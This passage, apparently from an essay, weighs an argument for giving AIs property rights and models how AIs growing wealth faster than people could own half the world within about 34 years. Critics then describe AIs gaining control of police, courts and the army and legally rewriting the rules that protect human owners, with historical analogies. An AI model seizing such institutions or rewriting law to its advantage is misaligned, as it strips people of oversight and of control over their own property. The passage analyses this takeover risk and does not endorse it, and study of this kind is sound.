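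One difficulty is that AIs might manage their wealth better than people do. In a 2024 online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that this depends partly on whether people stay relatively good at producing something, and that work only people could do might grow in importance, just as manufacturing's share of the economy fell in the twentieth century as manufacturing became more productive. But this again assumes that people can do work worth paying for.

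If they do not, AIs could come to own most things without stealing anything. Suppose AIs start with 1 percent of the world's wealth and increase it by 20 percent a year, while human wealth grows by 5 percent. After about 34 years, AIs own half. People are then more than five times as rich as at the start, so in Barnett's terms nothing has gone wrong.

Critics reply that people would by then have lost control of the police, the courts and the army, as well as their share of the wealth. Whoever controls these institutions also shapes the law, so AIs that ran them could change the rules that protected human owners. Barnett's comparison with an individual in society leaves out who enforces the law. One person is weaker than everyone else combined, but the people who enforce the law are much like that person and want the same protection for themselves.

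Non-workers who kept their property usually had votes, relatives in power or some ability to revolt. European aristocrats lived off their land for centuries, but they also commanded armies and sat in legislatures. Many British aristocrats stayed rich through industrialization, and the House of Lords could veto most laws until 1911. Russian nobles lost their estates within a year of the army's refusal to defend the tsar.

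A takeover of this kind could be legal. The Highland evictions mostly were, and crofters gained secure tenure only after many of them could vote for the Parliament that wrote the law.
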